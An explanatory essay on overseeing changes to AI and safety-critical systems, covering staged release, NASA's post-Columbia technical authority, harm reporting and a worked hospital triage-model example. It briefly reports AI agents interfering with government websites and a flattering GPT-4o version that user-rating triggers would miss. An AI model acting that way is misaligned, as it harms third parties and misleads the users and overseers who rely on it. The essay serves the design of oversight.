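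Regulators can vary how closely they monitor devices in the same way. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of AI devices by June 2026, too many for regulators to monitor every device closely. The Paragon Institute (2025), a policy research group, proposes concentrating on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients.

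The evidence for graded approval is mixed. The software surveys found no significant link between it and performance, and nobody knows how much it has contributed to aviation's good record.

Developers also have a reason to understate the risk of their own changes, as Boeing's handling of MCAS showed. A reviewer can discourage this by checking a random sample of the changes that developers call low-risk. If developers graded the risk of 20 changes too low, a 5% sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one.

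### What can staged release catch?

In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. Software monitors agreed measurements and restores the old version if any of them crosses a limit. If CrowdStrike had stopped its faulty update after sending it to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The first group of users has to be large enough for the fault to appear. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 users, but is almost certain to appear among the first 10,000. Harm that takes months to develop may not appear in a group of either size before the release is complete.

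The measurements also have to detect the harm. A trigger based on users' ratings would not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, because its trial users liked it. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose at least some of the triggers.

Finally, the operator needs a working version to go back to. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for managing clinical AI, includes a log of changes and a way for hospital units to return to an earlier version.

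### What happened to NASA's independent technical authority?

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members. Foam had struck its wing during launch. Investigators found that NASA's safety staff could not be an effective voice because they depended on the Shuttle programme for funding and in other ways. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported.

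The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent engineering authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define an anomaly mattered because foam had struck shuttles before, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a routine maintenance problem.

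The authority would need people skilled enough to overrule the programme's own engineers, and it might delay a launch over a problem that turned out to be harmless.

NASA adopted much of this design and then changed it. By 2005 its chief engineer had given selected experts, called warrant holders, authority over technical safety requirements. They did not report to programme managers, and a headquarters fund paid for their work. In 2006 NASA began moving this authority into the existing engineering departments at its centres and dropping the warrants. Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, still barred programme managers from changing the safety requirements themselves.

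According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, authority now passes from the administrator through senior officials and centre directors to selected people at each centre, who approve waivers. Programme managers remain responsible for safety. NASA has kept the two roles separate, but without the single independent body that the board proposed.

The Shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

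Other independent reviews at NASA became weaker. In 2015 the agency closed the office that organised expert boards to review its projects, and put the divisions responsible for the projects in charge of the boards. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) found that this could create a conflict of interest. In 2022 NASA created a new post to support the reviews, but gave it no budget of its own and no power to make the divisions act.

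An authority can also lose strength without being reorganised. In February 2026 NASA's safety advisory panel warned that staff losses, leadership changes and uncertain budgets could weaken oversight, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). Keeping an authority's funding separate from a programme's budget helps little if the whole agency cannot afford enough experts.

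### How could affected outsiders report harm?

If reports of harm go to an outside body as well as the developer, that body can notice the same fault in several places. With such reporting, a hospital using the Therac-25 could have learned about earlier burns without relying on AECL. The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of deaths, injuries and device malfunctions. Manufacturers and hospitals must report some of these, and patients can report them voluntarily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes MAUDE as part of the FDA's monitoring of AI devices.

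Such reports give reviewers information that does not come from the developer. But someone has to sort them, and many will be duplicates or give the wrong cause. People also have to connect the harm with the system before they can report it. A patient who waits too long in an emergency department may never learn that a model ranked other patients higher, or how to complain, unless the hospital tells them.

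A duty to report would have only partly shortened the delays in the two AI incidents of 2026 in which models interfered with government websites. If OpenAI and Anthropic had told the affected agencies within a day of learning what their models had done, the delay would have fallen from 83 days to at most 55 in one case and from 81 days to 73 in the other. An agent could shorten the rest of the delay by giving its developer's name and a contact address on every website it used, so that the site's owner could complain first.

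### Who would approve changes to a hospital's triage model?

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which adults in its emergency department should see a doctor immediately. About 1,000 patients arrive each week, and the developer talks to the nurses and updates the model weekly.

In the United States, such a model would probably need the FDA's permission. In April 2026 the FDA cleared a Bayesian Health device that uses 115 items from patients' records to flag a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Innolitics lists it without a change plan, so its manufacturer would probably need new permission for any significant change.

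The invented hospital has a plan and a safety board. The board's members do not answer to the head of the emergency department, and the developer does not pay them. The table shows one way to divide the decisions.

| Change | Who may approve it | What triggers reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording on an alarm | A second engineer at the developer, after nurses have tried it | Nurses misread it, or any patient's score changes |
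| Data from a new brand of heart monitor | The hospital's safety staff, under the plan | More than 1% of readings are missing or impossible |
| Weekly retraining on recent patients | An independent tester, using the plan's pass marks | Accuracy falls below a pass mark, overall or for any group of patients |
| Use for children as well as adults | The FDA, after a new application | Missed emergencies among children exceed the agreed limit |
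| A new alarm threshold | The safety board, and also the FDA if the plan does not cover it | Missed emergencies exceed the agreed limit |

The wording fix should not change any score, so a program can check it in seconds by running both versions on the same records. Switching to the new monitor is harder to reverse because the old version may be unable to read the new one's data, so nurses must be ready to sort patients without the model.

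Weekly retraining suits a pre-approved plan, but staged release would add little at one hospital. A tenth of a week's patients is 100 people, too few to reveal a rare fault. The tester could instead run the new version silently beside the old one for a week and compare the two versions' scores for all 1,000 patients before any nurse saw the new scores. Each update would arrive a week later, but the hospital would still get one every week.

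The new threshold needs much more scrutiny than the retraining, even though it changes only one number. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have real emergencies. At the old threshold, the alarm sounds for 46 of them and for 150 other patients. At the new one, it sounds for 43 of them and for 60 other patients. Nurses would probably welcome 90 fewer false alarms a week, but they would be less likely to notice that missed emergencies had risen from four to seven.

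The new threshold might still be better if nurses responded faster to the remaining alarms. But an engineer who heard only from nurses would have little reason to ask about the three extra patients, so someone else has to.

That check doesn't have to be slow. If the hospital knew which of last year's patients had emergencies, the safety board could apply the new threshold to their stored scores. It would find, before putting anyone at risk, that the new threshold missed about 156 more emergencies among 52,000 patients than the old one. After release, the board should examine every patient who set off no alarm but soon needed intensive care. A random sample would be less reliable. If the board picked 100 of the 897 patients who set off no alarm in a week, it would have about a 44% chance of missing all seven emergencies among them.

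### Can outsiders know enough to judge?

Developers can fairly object that outsiders often lack the knowledge to judge a system. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft briefly lost full control after propulsion failures while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had chosen to be only lightly involved in the spacecraft's development. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, later concluded that this left the agency without the knowledge to certify Starliner confidently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

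Reviewers can have access without depending on the developer. They can attend meetings, read raw test data and run the system themselves while someone else appoints and pays them. NASA's review boards seem to need both access and independence. The inspector general's survey found that board members could benefit from more contact with project staff, faster access to data, and more freedom to give their opinions without undue influence.

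This answer fails if almost everyone who understands a system works for its developer or hopes to. Nearly half of the respondents to the inspector general's survey said that some roles on NASA's boards were especially hard to fill, partly because the agency preferred civil servants. A company building an unfamiliar kind of AI may have even fewer qualified outsiders to choose from. It may also be able to withdraw their access after a harsh report, unless a law or contract prevents this. Reviewers would still need to be rotated even if they had secure access and outside pay.

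### What if there is no time for review?

In an emergency, waiting for approval can do more harm than a bad update. Suppose the hospital discovers on a Saturday night that its triage model overlooks patients with a new infection. The developer could release a fix at once if a second engineer agreed, and an independent reviewer would then have three days to examine it. If the reviewer hadn't approved the fix by then, the hospital would go back to the old version or stop using the model, so that an unreviewed fix couldn't stay in use indefinitely.

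Review after the fact cannot undo immediate harm, such as the deaths in Minab. Strike decisions need limits that commanders accept before an emergency, such as a rule against striking any target whose record has expired. Even then, a commander may face a case that no one foresaw when writing the rule.

Reversing the repair can also be dangerous. By the third day, the hospital's nurses may rely on the repaired model, and the old version would still miss the infection. The reviewer may then have to choose between two faulty versions, or ask the hospital to manage without either when it is busiest.

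Developers may also call ordinary changes emergencies to avoid waiting. The reviewer should therefore track how often they use the emergency route. If emergency releases rise from 2% to 20% of all releases, either the system has serious problems or developers are bypassing review.
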